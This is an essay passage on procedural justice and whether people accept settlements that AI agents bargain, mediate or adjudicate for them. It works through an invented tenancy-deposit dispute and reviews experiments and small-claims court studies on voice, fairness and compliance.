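# Procedural justice and whether people accept outcomes AI agents bargained for them

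## The question and the argument behind it

Procedural justice is the fairness of the way people reach an outcome, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome itself. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied it since the 1970s, largely because people often accept a disappointing result when they think the procedure was fair, which self-interest alone would not predict. Having taken part seems to be much of what makes a procedure look fair to them. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task for someone without step-by-step instructions. Such programs can now negotiate a bill, guide two people towards a settlement or draft an arbitrator's ruling, and sometimes they will do it better than the person could have. Whether people accept the better result as readily as a worse one they helped produce is a separate and mostly empirical question.

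### A disputed deposit

Suppose a tenant moves out and her landlord refuses to return her 900-pound deposit, citing a scorched worktop and a filthy oven. She says the worktop was already marked when she moved in. She would recover 400 pounds if she haggled with him in person and 520 if an AI agent haggled for her. The dispute and the figures are invented for illustration.

The tenant is the *principal*, the person a representative bargains for, and the agent is her *AI representative*. The landlord is the *counterparty*, the person on the other side. If he also uses an agent, he is both a counterparty and a principal.

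In the United Kingdom, a real dispute of this kind can go through negotiation, mediation and adjudication. According to the government guide *Resolving issues with your tenant*, the landlord and tenant may agree on a deduction themselves. If they can't, the scheme that protects the deposit offers a free service in which the landlord must provide evidence of the damage and the tenant can contest it. The scheme may offer mediation, and if the two sides don't settle, an adjudicator decides. According to another government guide, *Tenancy deposit protection*, both sides have to agree to use the service, and the adjudicator's decision is final. AI could in principle do the work at each stage, but the tenant would give up something different each time.

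### What a person hands over

In a negotiation the parties settle the matter between themselves. A tenant who negotiates in person chooses her arguments, hears the landlord's reasons, decides when to concede and accepts or rejects the final deal. If an AI negotiates for her, she gives up the talking and the tactical choices. She may also give up the final decision, unless the deal needs her approval (ratification) before it binds her. She still has whatever control she exercised through her instructions.

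That is a bigger step than getting help from an AI. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a south London renter who looked up the rents of similar flats and had an AI model draft his challenge to a rent increase. The tribunal cut his rent by about 279 dollars a month. He still made the case himself, and the AI arguably let him take part in a proceeding he might otherwise have skipped. Such help seems to be spreading. The UK's Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2024, and *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI-prepared submissions among the causes, along with housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

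A mediator is a neutral third party who helps people reach an agreement and cannot impose one. If an AI mediates, the tenant still speaks for herself and can still refuse. But she loses a human mediator who might sympathise with her and whom the landlord might be embarrassed to stonewall.

An adjudicator decides the case, as in arbitration, where the parties agree to be bound by a private decision-maker's ruling. Here the tenant gives up power over the result when she agrees to the service, whether the adjudicator is a person or an AI. If it is an AI, she can submit the same photographs and letter, but no person weighs them or answers for the decision.

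"Handing the task to AI" covers two different substitutions. In negotiation the AI replaces the tenant, while in mediation and adjudication it replaces a neutral human and the tenant's own role may hardly change. A tenant who sends her brother or a solicitor to negotiate also gives up speaking for herself. An experiment that compares an AI representative only with bargaining in person therefore cannot show whether people object to the AI or to their own absence.

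Of the three tasks, negotiation affects by far the most people. Barendrecht, in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, reports World Justice Project surveys covering cities in 100 countries. Of the legal problems that had ended, 34% ended by agreement between the parties and another 18% ended with one side doing what the other wanted. Courts and other formal authorities accounted for 3.1%, and mediation and arbitration together for 1.6%. Acceptance also matters more immediately in negotiation than in adjudication, because a settlement requires both sides to accept it, while a ruling stands whether or not the loser likes it.

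In 2026 consumers already have AI agents that bargain for them, but AI adjudication has moved more slowly. Meta launched one such agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September and says it can negotiate on users' behalf (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Human contractors quietly placed some of Muse's calls, according to internal posts described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other personal agents in the United States dispute bills with customer service at insurers and telephone companies (Loupia, 2026, *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*), and in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) agents closed 186 real sales for the company's own staff. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction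 disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator finalising each award (AAA-ICDR, 2025). By March 2026 it had not yet produced an award, partly because both sides must consent to its use, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

### Fair procedures, fair shares and good results

People who call a deal "fair" or "good" can easily confuse three ideas. *Procedural justice* is the fairness of how the parties reached the deal. The Justice Action Coalition, a group of governments, international organisations and NGOs, is drawing up criteria for judging dispute services. According to Barendrecht, its criteria for procedural justice are likely to be being heard, being able to participate in solutions, being respected as a person and being able to correct mistakes. *Distributive justice* is the fairness of who gets what. *Outcome favourability* is how good a result is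 for the person judging it, whether or not it is fair.

If an honest bill for the worktop and the oven would be 450 pounds, a fair division of the deposit returns the other 450 to the tenant. The 400 she gets in person is then 50 too little, and the 520 she gets through the AI is 70 too much. The AI's result is more favourable to her but less fair, and it leaves the landlord with 380 pounds instead of 500. In the argument that follows, a "better outcome" means one more favourable to the person who delegated, whether or not it is fair.

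### The argument in four premises

The worry about delegation can be set out like this:

1. People accept an outcome more readily when they judge the process fair.
2. Taking part is much of what makes a process seem fair.
3. Handing the task to AI removes or weakens taking part.
4. A better outcome does not make up for the loss.

Therefore delegation to AI lowers acceptance even when the outcome is better.

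In the deposit case, the conclusion is that the tenant will be less willing to accept her 520 pounds than she would have been to accept 400. Accepting could mean that she says she is satisfied, signs, or leaves the matter alone afterwards, and researchers have measured acceptance in all these ways. The premises are claims about psychology and about how AI systems work in practice, so each could be true of some disputes and false of others.

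The first premise would fail if the tenant cared only about the money. Suppose two tenants each get 520 pounds back, one after a process she considers fair and the other after a process she considers rigged. If both accept the money equally willingly, perceived fairness has no effect on acceptance. The premise would also fail if the tenant called the process fair *because* she did well out of it. Surveys would then show fairness and acceptance rising together even though the process influenced neither. Only a study that varies the procedure and holds the money fixed can rule this out. Barendrecht states that parties are more likely to comply with a decision if they participated in it or find it acceptable, but he cites no study at that point, and the second half of the claim is close to a truism.

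The argument depends heavily on how much "much of" covers in the second premise. Being respected and being able to get errors corrected are also on the Justice Action Coalition's list, and a person can have both without speaking in the negotiation. Perhaps the tenant wants somebody to look properly at the check-in photographs of the worktop. If so, she would think a process fair if it examined them carefully, even if nobody asked for her opinion, and a long, courteous conversation with a landlord who ignored them would seem unfair to her. The premise would then be wrong about her, and she would lose little by delegating. Theories of *voice*, the chance to put one's case before the outcome is settled, differ on why speaking matters to people, and they give different predictions for a case like hers.

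The design of an AI agent can probably do more to falsify the third premise than any of the others, even though it looks almost true by definition. In person, the tenant may get flustered and forget the photographs, and the landlord may talk over her. With an agent, she could spend 15 minutes explaining what happened, set a minimum of £450, insist that the agent raise the broken extractor fan, read the landlord's replies and approve the final figure. She would then have put more of her case, despite saying less to the landlord herself. If she could neither explain what happened nor approve the final figure, the premise would hold again.

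The argument also assumes that she would have haggled without the agent, but many people do not bother. Barendrecht notes that in surveys around one in ten people with a legal problem take no action on it. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* quotes a working mother who used to let online returns go because they were too annoying, and who got 250 dollars back once she passed them to an agent. This is only one anecdote, and a return is simpler than a negotiation. Still, someone like her would not have made a claim herself, so using an agent did not reduce her participation.

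An experiment on AI judges bears on both the second and third premises. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that participants rated a hearing less fair when an algorithm decided instead of a human, as summarised in Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy's *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*. In their statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 29% of that drop to beliefs about accuracy and only 2% to voice. Participants did see the AI process as less fair, but mostly for reasons other than the one the argument gives. The experiment concerned adjudication, where the parties can still submit their case, so voice might explain much more of the drop in a negotiation where the tenant says nothing at all.

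The fourth premise could at least be tested by asking the tenant what sum, won by the AI, would be exactly as acceptable to her as 400 pounds she had haggled for herself. If she answers 450, she values taking part at 50 pounds, the extra 120 more than covers it, and the premise fails. If she answers 600, she values taking part at 200, and the AI's 520 is 80 short. She would presumably accept the return of the whole 900, so the premise has to mean that improvements of the size AI representatives actually deliver are usually too small, not that no improvement is ever enough. On that reading, it could be true of this year's agents and false of next year's even if what people care about stays the same.

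In practice, though, the tenant never sees the 400. She compares the 520 with what she had hoped for, which AI can also change. Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that clients who consult AI arrive with unrealistic expectations, which makes cases harder to settle. A tenant whose chatbot told her she was owed 850 pounds may well reject 520. AI would then have made her less likely to accept, but not by taking away her part in the process.

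The four premises also don't guarantee the conclusion, because delegation could still raise acceptance if AI made the process seem fairer in some other way. In the studies that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review, many people preferred algorithms in legal settings for their consistency, accuracy and impartiality. A tenant who expects to be bullied might miss having her say but still think the AI's negotiation was fairer overall. The argument therefore holds only if other things are equal, and in practice they often won't be. Much of that research predates today's language models and deals mainly with AI that decides cases, so it is uncertain how far it applies to an agent that bargains for one side.

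The argument is about the tenant, but a settlement also needs the landlord's agreement. The extra 120 pounds the AI wins comes out of his share, and he has to negotiate with a machine. If he rejects a deal that leaves him 380 pounds, he might object to the amount or to the machine. Checking whether he accepts the same 380 pounds from the tenant in person would show which. How the agent won the money also matters. Barendrecht reports that over-asking, low offers, delay and threats to walk away get better results in bargaining, but also lead to more deadlocks and damaged relationships. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends out its own agents to negotiate.

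## Voice and being heard

The second premise is that taking part is much of what makes a process seem fair. It goes back to John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, who began testing courtroom procedures on students in the early 1970s. They found that American students were often content to let a judge decide but wanted influence over the case presented to the judge. By contrast, a tenant represented by an AI may be able to refuse the deal but have no part in arguing for it.

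### Control over the case and control over the result

Thibaut and Walker distinguished *process control*, which is influence over what one's side says and presents, from *decision control*, which is power over the outcome, such as a veto. *Efficient Procedure* (Lea and Walker, 1979) ranks procedures by how much of both kinds of control the disputants keep. They keep all of it in bargaining, while a third party has all of it in an "autocratic" procedure. Between these, from most disputant control to least, are mediation, the moot (in which the disputants and a third party must all agree on a resolution) and arbitration. An American trial is close to arbitration, because the judge or jury decides while the parties' lawyers present the evidence. The idealised inquisitorial trial of continental Europe, in which the judge leads the inquiry, is close to the autocratic procedure.

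Procedures can be placed on a single line when people's control over the arguing and their control over the outcome increase and decrease together. A tenant who must approve her AI's deal is hard to place on that line because she keeps her veto but gives up most of the arguing. Most of the early experiments involved people with no power over the verdict, so they are better evidence of how much voice matters in adjudication than of how much it matters to someone who can reject the deal.

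Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* of the pair's 1975 book describes one of these experiments, in which participants were accused of illegal business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and left the rest uninformed. Each participant then went through an adversary or inquisitorial trial and heard a verdict. Both participants and observers favoured the adversary trial.

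A later experiment, *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, addresses the concern that people call a process fair only because it gave them a good result. Researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe that they faced a charge they knew to be false, tried them by an adversary or a nonadversary procedure, and then told them that they had won or lost. The students thought the adversary trial was fairer and its verdict fairer, more accurate and more satisfying. The researchers varied the verdict as well as the procedure, so a better result can't easily explain the difference.

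Diamond and Zeisel's main objection is that the inquisitorial trials in these studies were sometimes parodies of real ones. In European courts, lawyers suggest most of the evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. Casper, Tyler and Fisher (1988), in *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases*, add the common criticisms that the stakes in the laboratory were low and that students may differ from real litigants. Diamond and Zeisel's objection is serious for comparisons of legal systems but matters less for delegation to AI, because a badly designed agent could leave its user with as little influence as the most extreme laboratory procedure.

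### Who did the talking

People liked the adversary procedure even though it mostly didn't let them speak for themselves. In the version that LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) described to students in *Procedure*, each disputant chose a representative from a pool of law students, met that person beforehand to hand over and discuss the facts, and then left the presentation to the representative.

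In the experiment, 128 student volunteers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg read about an assault case between two friends, Adams and Zemp. Ten pieces of evidence favoured Zemp and four favoured Adams. Most of the students played a disputant, and the law students played the third party. The researchers told them that the winner would get five dollars and that they could choose the procedure. Half of the students then rated how much they would like to use each of 12 procedures, on a scale from −15 to +15, while the other half judged what each procedure was like.

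Two of the 12 procedures, "arbitration" and "adversary", have a third party hear both sides and decide. Disputants present their own cases in arbitration, while representatives they choose present them in the adversary procedure. When a third party was going to decide, students in both cities preferred the adversary procedure, so they would rather have had someone else speak for them. They may have expected a law student to argue better than they could, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure this.

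The researchers also measured how closely the students' judgements of fairness were related to other features of the procedures, on a scale from −1 to 1. Students tended to judge a procedure fairer when it gave the stronger party more opportunity to present evidence (0.67), and less fair when it gave a third party more control over the decision (−0.72). Whether representatives or investigators took part was only weakly related to fairness (0.18), but it was strongly related to how pleasant the procedure seemed (0.94). The researchers thought this was probably because representatives and investigators spare the disputants a direct confrontation.

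This is encouraging for delegation, but the 0.18 figure combines a lawyer who works for the disputant with an investigator who works for the court. The students also rated descriptions on cards and never went through a hearing. The theory requires a distinction between control over the presentation of evidence and control over the decision, but the students did not treat the two as separate. LaTour and colleagues attributed this to the wording of their question, which may be right but is also a convenient explanation.

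In *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, Latour (1978) studied the lawyer's roles separately. He put each of 99 male undergraduates who believed they were innocent through one of four trials. Each trial after the first added one feature to the previous trial.

| Procedure | Attorneys | Whom they work for | Who picks the defendant's attorney |
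|---|---|---|---|
| Single investigator | One | The court | The court |
| Double investigator | Two | The court | The court |
| Assigned adversary | Two | One for each side | The court |
| Choice adversary | Two | One for each side | The defendant |

Only the trial with all the added features left defendants significantly more satisfied than the single investigator. The same was true of their satisfaction with a guilty verdict. An assigned lawyer on the defendant's side was therefore not enough to raise satisfaction significantly. Diamond and Zeisel, describing what appears to be the same experiment, report that each feature raised satisfaction by an equal amount. The two accounts are compatible if each feature raised satisfaction a little and only the total increase was statistically significant, which is plausible with about 25 people in each group.

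People can apparently exercise process control through a representative, at least a human one, but they also seem to value choosing that representative. By analogy, an AI agent that a tenant picks and briefs herself should do better than one that a letting platform assigns to her. Latour suspected that the opportunity to present evidence explained the effect, and an AI agent could give or deny people that opportunity.

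### Speaking after the decision

In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger extended the idea from the courtroom to the division of rewards. His experiment varied whether people who were getting an unfair share could express an opinion about the division, and whether their share improved over time. His term for having a say, *voice*, has since largely replaced "process control". Folger and his colleagues later called the increase in satisfaction that comes from having a say the *fair process effect*. Bobocel and Gosse (2015) report in *Procedural Justice* that researchers have repeatedly found that having a say makes people more willing to accept outcomes, including ones they don't want.

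Researchers still disagree about why voice has this effect. Thibaut and Walker gave an *instrumental* explanation, in which people want to put their case because it may change the result. On this view, voice is a weak form of decision control. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a *relational* explanation, in which people care how an authority treats them because they infer from it whether they are valued members of the group. They take being listened to as a sign that they are.

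In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value voice only as a means of getting a better result. They set 179 undergraduates a goal for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer affect the goal, and some gave no opinion. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. Voice therefore made the procedure seem fairer even when it could not change the result. The students' sense of control explained some of the benefit of voice but not all of it.

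Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The advantage of speaking early suggests that people hope to influence the result, and the advantage of speaking late suggests that they also want something else. The experiment can't show that this is standing in a group, because some people may simply like to say what they think. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) offers some support for that reading. Participants in two studies appraised their own written work after hearing that their appraisal would have either more or less influence on the official evaluation. The more they appreciated having a say, the fairer they thought the process and the result. But this is a correlation between two self-reports from the same people, and those who already felt fairly treated may have remembered their say more favorably.

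Kees van den Bos and colleagues offer a further explanation, the *fairness heuristic*. People often can't tell whether an outcome is good, for instance because they don't know what others received, so they use the fairness of the process as a clue. The tenant with 520 pounds can't tell either, because she doesn't know what she would have got in person or what other tenants get for a scorched worktop.

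### How much of fairness is voice?

Voice is one item on longer lists. Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied how groups divide resources, suggested in 1980 that people judge a procedure by six rules, which Bobocel and Gosse set out:

- *Consistency*: the procedure treats everyone alike and stays the same over time.
- *Bias suppression*: it keeps out self-interest and preconceptions.
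- *Accuracy*: it rests on as much good information and informed opinion as possible.
- *Correctability*: it offers ways to change or reverse wrong decisions.
- *Representativeness*: it reflects the concerns of everyone it affects.
- *Ethicality*: it fits the moral values of the person judging it.

Leventhal's criteria for fair procedures were mostly speculation when he published them, but later studies have supported them. Most researchers treat voice as part of one of them, representativeness. *What Is Procedural Justice?* points out that this is the only criterion Leventhal shares with Thibaut and Walker, and that he left it unclear whether he meant a say in the process, a say in the decision or both.

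According to Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2011), in *Procedural Justice and the Rule of Law*, researchers largely agree on four elements of procedural justice: voice, the neutrality of the decision-maker, respect, and trustworthy motives, meaning that the decision-maker seems to be sincerely trying to do right by the people involved. Most of the psychological evidence, however, comes from settings with a judge, arbitrator or other authority. In negotiation, where there is no such authority, researchers have found a strong role for voice and respect but mixed results for neutrality and trust.

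Hollander-Blumoff (2017), in *Fairness Beyond the Adversary System*, explains that hardly anyone expects the other side's lawyer to be neutral, since that lawyer's job is to be partial. Trust still matters, but here it means believing that the lawyer is telling the truth and that the other side will keep the agreement. Courtesy and a willingness to listen still matter in much the same way.

So the second premise is probably stronger for negotiation than for adjudication. A tenant before an adjudicator can take comfort from the adjudicator's impartiality even if she says little. When she negotiates with her landlord, she has no impartial person to rely on, so much more depends on whether he listens to her and treats her decently. This is a problem for AI representatives, because in negotiation they speak in the person's place.

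### When the listener is a machine

On the instrumental account, it shouldn't matter who or what listens, provided that what people say can affect the result. An AI adjudicator that examined every photograph of the worktop would give the tenant as much voice as a careful human would, and more than a hurried one. She would have to believe that it had examined them, though. Psychologists measure how fair a process seems, so she would give an AI little credit for fairness if it weighed her evidence without showing it.

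On the relational account, being heard by a machine should matter much less. A judge's attention is informative because the judge belongs to the community whose regard the tenant wants, and because a busy person gives up time to listen. A program doesn't belong to that community and can be equally polite to everyone, so the tenant learns little about her standing from how it treats her. She might even take the use of AI to mean that the people who installed it didn't think her case was worth a person's time. But someone who expects a human official to be rude or dismissive would have less to lose, and may be better off with no signal about her standing than with a bad one.

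Under Leventhal's rules, a machine could do well on consistency, and its designers can build in a way to correct mistakes. Its accuracy and bias would depend on the system. It could still fail on ethicality if people think it simply wrong for a machine to decide about them. Of Tyler's elements, trustworthy motives seem the hardest for a machine to demonstrate. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler note that people infer an authority's motives from its conduct, particularly from evidence that it considered their views. An AI can provide such evidence by giving a reasoned reply to each of the tenant's points. She might then credit the organisation behind it with good intentions, or decide that the replies are only for show.

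In the two laboratory studies of *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000), people's motivation to speak up varied with the characteristics of the human authority hearing their grievance. Replacing that authority with software would probably affect their motivation too, though it might make some people more eager to speak and others less.

### When having a say makes things worse

Voice can also backfire, which researchers call the *frustration effect*. In experiments Folger and his colleagues published in 1979, people who had expressed an opinion and then learned that a peer also thought the outcome unfair were less satisfied than people who had no say. Unlike people who were never consulted, those who gave their opinion and were overruled can't suppose that the decision-maker didn't know what they thought.

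This is a hazard for conversational AI, which can easily invite people to explain themselves. Suppose an agent spends 15 minutes asking the tenant about her kitchen, assures her that it understands, and then settles without mentioning the broken extractor fan. If she reads the transcript, she will probably be angrier than if she had filled in a form with a box for the amount. But late or fruitless voice doesn't always do harm. In the 1990 experiment, the students who spoke after the decision still rated the procedure fairer than those who stayed silent. Presumably it matters whether the invitation to speak looks sincere, and nobody in that experiment had reason to feel tricked.

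Culture also affects what people want from a procedure, but early studies comparing Americans with Western Europeans found only minor differences, according to Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994). Students in Chapel Hill and Hamburg did disagree sharply about decision control. The Americans generally wanted a third party to decide and liked direct bargaining least, while the Germans disliked leaving the decision to a third party and liked mediation with representatives best. But students in both cities wanted the fullest opportunity to present evidence, so they disagreed much more about who should decide than about whether people should be heard.

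Two student populations provide limited evidence. Joel Brockner and colleagues, in *Culture and Procedural Justice* (2001), looked at a wider range of countries and found that a lack of voice bothered people less in cultures that accept large differences in power. People there may not expect someone of higher status to ask for their opinion. A tenant who thinks of her landlord as a social superior might likewise mind less about being left out when an AI agent bargains for her, and might be glad to avoid the conversation.

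The strength of a person's evidence may also matter. LaTour and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with weak evidence preferred procedures that limited the third party's control, while people with strong evidence were more willing to trust the decision-maker. Their own, larger study found no overall difference between the two groups. If the earlier result is right, a tenant with no check-in photographs should be more reluctant to hand over her case than a tenant with many.

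### Being heard through a lawyer

Human lawyers are the obvious precedent for AI representatives, but research on them has a large gap. In *Just Negotiation*, Hollander-Blumoff (2010) observes that lawyers conduct most legal negotiations, usually without their clients present, whereas psychologists have mainly studied people who receive a decision about their own affairs. It is therefore unclear whether a client gets any of the benefit when the other side treats her lawyer fairly.

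In an experiment by Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler, law students played attorneys negotiating a contract dispute. Those who felt that the process was fair and that the other side had treated them fairly were more satisfied with the deal and more eager to recommend it to their clients. This is good evidence that negotiators care about being heard, but the clients were imaginary, so the experiment didn't measure how clients respond. A real client would hear about the negotiation from a lawyer, whose enthusiasm might influence the client's view of the deal. A tenant represented by an AI may have no person on her side who took part in the negotiation and could tell her what it was like.

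Litigants seem more willing to give up speaking than the second premise would suggest. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* (Shestowsky, 2016) surveyed 413 people in California, Oregon and Utah shortly after their civil cases were filed in state court. They particularly liked procedures in which an attorney would speak for them, and least liked those in which they would talk freely with the other party. Yet they wanted to be present while the dispute was resolved.

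People whose dispute has reached a court have often already tried talking and failed, so they may be unusually keen to avoid more of it. They were also surveyed before the process took place, and some might have felt differently after sitting through it in silence. Even so, the survey suggests that a litigant can want to be in the room without wanting to speak. Most AI representatives take the user's instructions at the start and then bargain out of sight, which gives the user a say but not the presence these litigants wanted to keep. Letting the user watch the exchange as it happens and step in would come closer to sitting beside one's lawyer.

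This evidence doesn't settle whether people feel as heard when a lawyer speaks for them as when they speak for themselves. Latour's experiment comes closest, but it compared defendants who had a lawyer on their side with defendants whose case went through investigators working for the court.

### Does briefing an agent count as voice?

On the instrumental account, instructing an AI representative counts as voice to the extent that the instructions affect the deal. The tenant who tells her agent about the extractor fan has had a say if the agent uses the point to get 40 pounds off the landlord's claim, but not if it follows a fixed strategy and ignores her explanation, however long she spoke. Many users won't be able to tell whether their instructions affected the deal unless the agent shows them.

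The relational account gives less weight to being heard by her own agent, because she learns nothing from its attention about how the landlord regards her. She could learn that from his response, if he read what she wrote about the fan, took it seriously and replied civilly. An agent can pass that response on, but an efficient one would probably report only the figure. If the landlord has an agent too, he may never read her account, and then no human being has heard it. With a solicitor, at least another member of the community has listened to her and agreed to take her side.

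If people mainly value expressing themselves, the tenant's 15 minutes with the agent might do her some good whatever the landlord does. The fairness heuristic suggests that she would look for any sign of a proper process, such as a transcript or an explanation of why the agent conceded the oven. Under Leventhal's rules, she would judge the process by whether the agent got her facts right and whether she could correct it before it sent the wrong photograph.

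A variation on the 1990 experiment could separate the instrumental and relational accounts. Two groups of tenants would brief the same agent and receive the same 520 pounds. After the figure was final, one group would get a short note in which the landlord acknowledged what they had said about the fan. The note couldn't change the money, so it shouldn't make the process seem any fairer if the purely instrumental account is right. The relational account predicts that it would, but much less if the landlord had obviously had a chatbot write it.

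## Acceptance and how far a better outcome secures it

The argument's first premise is that people accept an outcome more readily when they judge the process fair, and its fourth is that a better outcome does not make up for losing their part in that process. Researchers have tested both ideas on people dealing with other people in courts, workplaces and mock negotiations. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they have used "acceptance" to mean several different things. For example, a tenant who feels unheard may still take the money.

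### Five meanings of acceptance

People can agree to a settlement without feeling satisfied with the result. McEwen and Maiman (1984) point out in *Mediation in Small Claims Court* that disputants may weigh the risk of losing at trial and then settle grudgingly. People also reject deals that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Hollander-Blumoff notes that players turn down some offers because they seem unfair.

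*Compliance* is doing what the agreement or ruling requires. In the deposit dispute, this applies mainly to the landlord, who has to hand over the money. *Not contesting* an outcome means not appealing it or reopening the argument. *Feeling obliged to obey* depends on perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision deserves to be followed, whether or not it morally does.

A person can do some of these things without the others. A landlord may comply because he fears a court order, without feeling obliged to pay. Maine's small claims courts once improved payment by making it easier for winners to collect, which presumably didn't change the losers' opinion of the judgments. Not contesting an outcome is an even weaker sign of acceptance, and it shows nothing about how either side feels when no appeal is possible. The adjudicator's decision in a British deposit dispute is final, and McEwen and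 Maiman quote a Maine judge telling litigants that they could not appeal an approved settlement.

People can also judge a process differently from its result. Wissler (1995) interviewed 281 litigants in the Boston area for *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*. On a five-point scale, those who settled in mediation rated the fairness of the process 4.35 on average, against 3.73 for those who went straight to trial. Their average ratings of the outcome, 3.58 and 3.27, were not statistically different. In Maine, however, mediation participants more often thought the outcome fair as well, according to a summary of McEwen and Maiman's *Small Claims Mediation in Maine* (1981).

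Few of the Boston litigants who went straight to trial completed an interview (36% in two of the courts and 16% in the other two), so those who did may not be typical. But Wissler interviewed another group who had tried mediation, failed to settle and then gone to trial. They rated the mediation 4.38 for fairness and the trial 3.43. The same people rated both, so the difference can't be due to mediation attracting people who are easier to please.

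### Fair treatment between negotiators

Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2008), in *Procedural justice in negotiation*, studied acceptance where no third party is in charge. One of their two studies was the simulation with law students as attorneys. Participants negotiated and then rated how fair the process was and how good and how fair the deal was. To measure acceptance, the researchers asked how strongly the students would recommend the agreement to their clients and how likely it was to be the basis of a good long-term outcome.

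Students' ratings of how fair the process was, how favourable the deal was and how fair the deal was all predicted acceptance. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler later wrote that process fairness was the strongest predictor of the three. Students who thought the process fair also found the negotiation more collaborative and more pleasant.

The researchers compared these ratings with the money each side got. In one negotiation, which was largely zero-sum, so a dollar more for one side was a dollar less for the other, how fairly people felt treated had no relationship to how much they won. This is some evidence against the idea that people call a process fair because they did well out of it, and against the worry that courteous treatment lulls them into bad deals. In the other negotiation, both sides could gain by finding better terms, and a fairer process went with a more even split of the extra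 value.

Both studies are correlational, however, because the researchers did not assign some participants a fair opponent and others an unfair one. A student who was pleased with the deal may have remembered the other side as courteous, and a cheerful student may have given high marks to everything. In a later study, Hollander-Blumoff found that courtesy and respect were the main influences on negotiators' ratings of fairness, and that outside observers could detect them too. The ratings therefore partly reflect how people behaved. To find out whether that behaviour made anyone more willing to accept the deal, an experimenter would have to instruct some negotiators to be dismissive while holding the deal fixed.

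The students also had no agreement to carry out. A mediation study by Dean Pruitt and colleagues gives better evidence of what happens afterwards, because they contacted the parties again six months later. According to Hollander-Blumoff, how fair people thought the mediation had been was a better predictor of whether they had kept the agreement than how happy they were with the outcome. This finding is also correlational, and easier disputes may have produced both fairer-seeming sessions and agreements that people could keep.

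### Who paid

McEwen and Maiman's study in Maine is useful because it measured whether people paid. In 1979 and 1980 they followed contested claims of up to $800 in six district courts. Some cases went to a mediator, some went to a judge, and in a few the parties settled on their own while they waited. The researchers interviewed litigants four to eight weeks after the case ended. If the defendant had not yet paid in full, they telephoned again 6 to 18 months after the case, usually to ask the plaintiff. The defendant ended up owing money in 316 cases.

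| How the case ended | Cases | Complied in full | Complied in part | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in mediation | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Settled by the parties alone | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Judgment after failed mediation | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

Defendants who settled in mediation were nearly twice as likely to pay in full as those who went straight to a judge. McEwen and Maiman attribute this to consent. A defendant who could have refused the deal, even if refusing would have been difficult, is partly responsible for it, whereas a judge's order is someone else's decision.

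Because the courts did not assign cases at random, mediation may have attracted more cooperative people. But in about 41% of the cases the parties said they had no choice of procedure, and the rate of full compliance was only slightly lower when the court had required mediation (78.0%) than when the parties had chosen it (82.2%).

A subtler problem is that a case counts as mediated only if the parties reached agreement, which leaves out the most stubborn defendants. A rough check using the table is to add the failed mediations back in. Of the 150 defendants who tried mediation and ended up owing something, 114 (76%) complied in full, which is still far above 44.5%. Businesses paid more reliably and were more common among those who tried mediation, but the gap remains among individuals alone, at 68% against 36%.

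The legal scholar Neil Vidmar offered another explanation, that defendants who admit owing part of a claim are more likely both to settle and to pay. Higher payment rates after mediation may therefore be due to the defendant's attitude rather than the procedure. In *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, McEwen and Maiman reanalysed Vidmar's data from an Ontario court and concluded that the procedure was the stronger influence. Vidmar replied in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, where he analysed the same data further and found that admitted liability was stronger. In Wissler's reading, both matter and the disagreement is over which matters more.

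The terms of the deal may matter too. In Boston, 38% of mediated agreements included a payment schedule, compared with 8% of judgments, and 31% had the defendant pay something immediately, which almost never happened after a trial. Some of the better compliance with mediated agreements may therefore come from arranging payments that people can manage. An AI agent could arrange such payments as well as a person could, regardless of how its involvement affected people's sense of having taken part.

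The 29 cases that the parties settled by themselves most resemble what an AI representative does, and they cast doubt on the idea that consent is enough. Only 13.8% of these defendants paid nothing, but the share who paid in full was barely higher than after a judgment. With so few cases, the true rates could be quite different. If the gap between negotiation and mediation is real, the mediator must add something to consent. McEwen and Maiman suggest that a mediator witnesses the commitment and may mark it with a signature or a handshake.

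### When a fair process matters most

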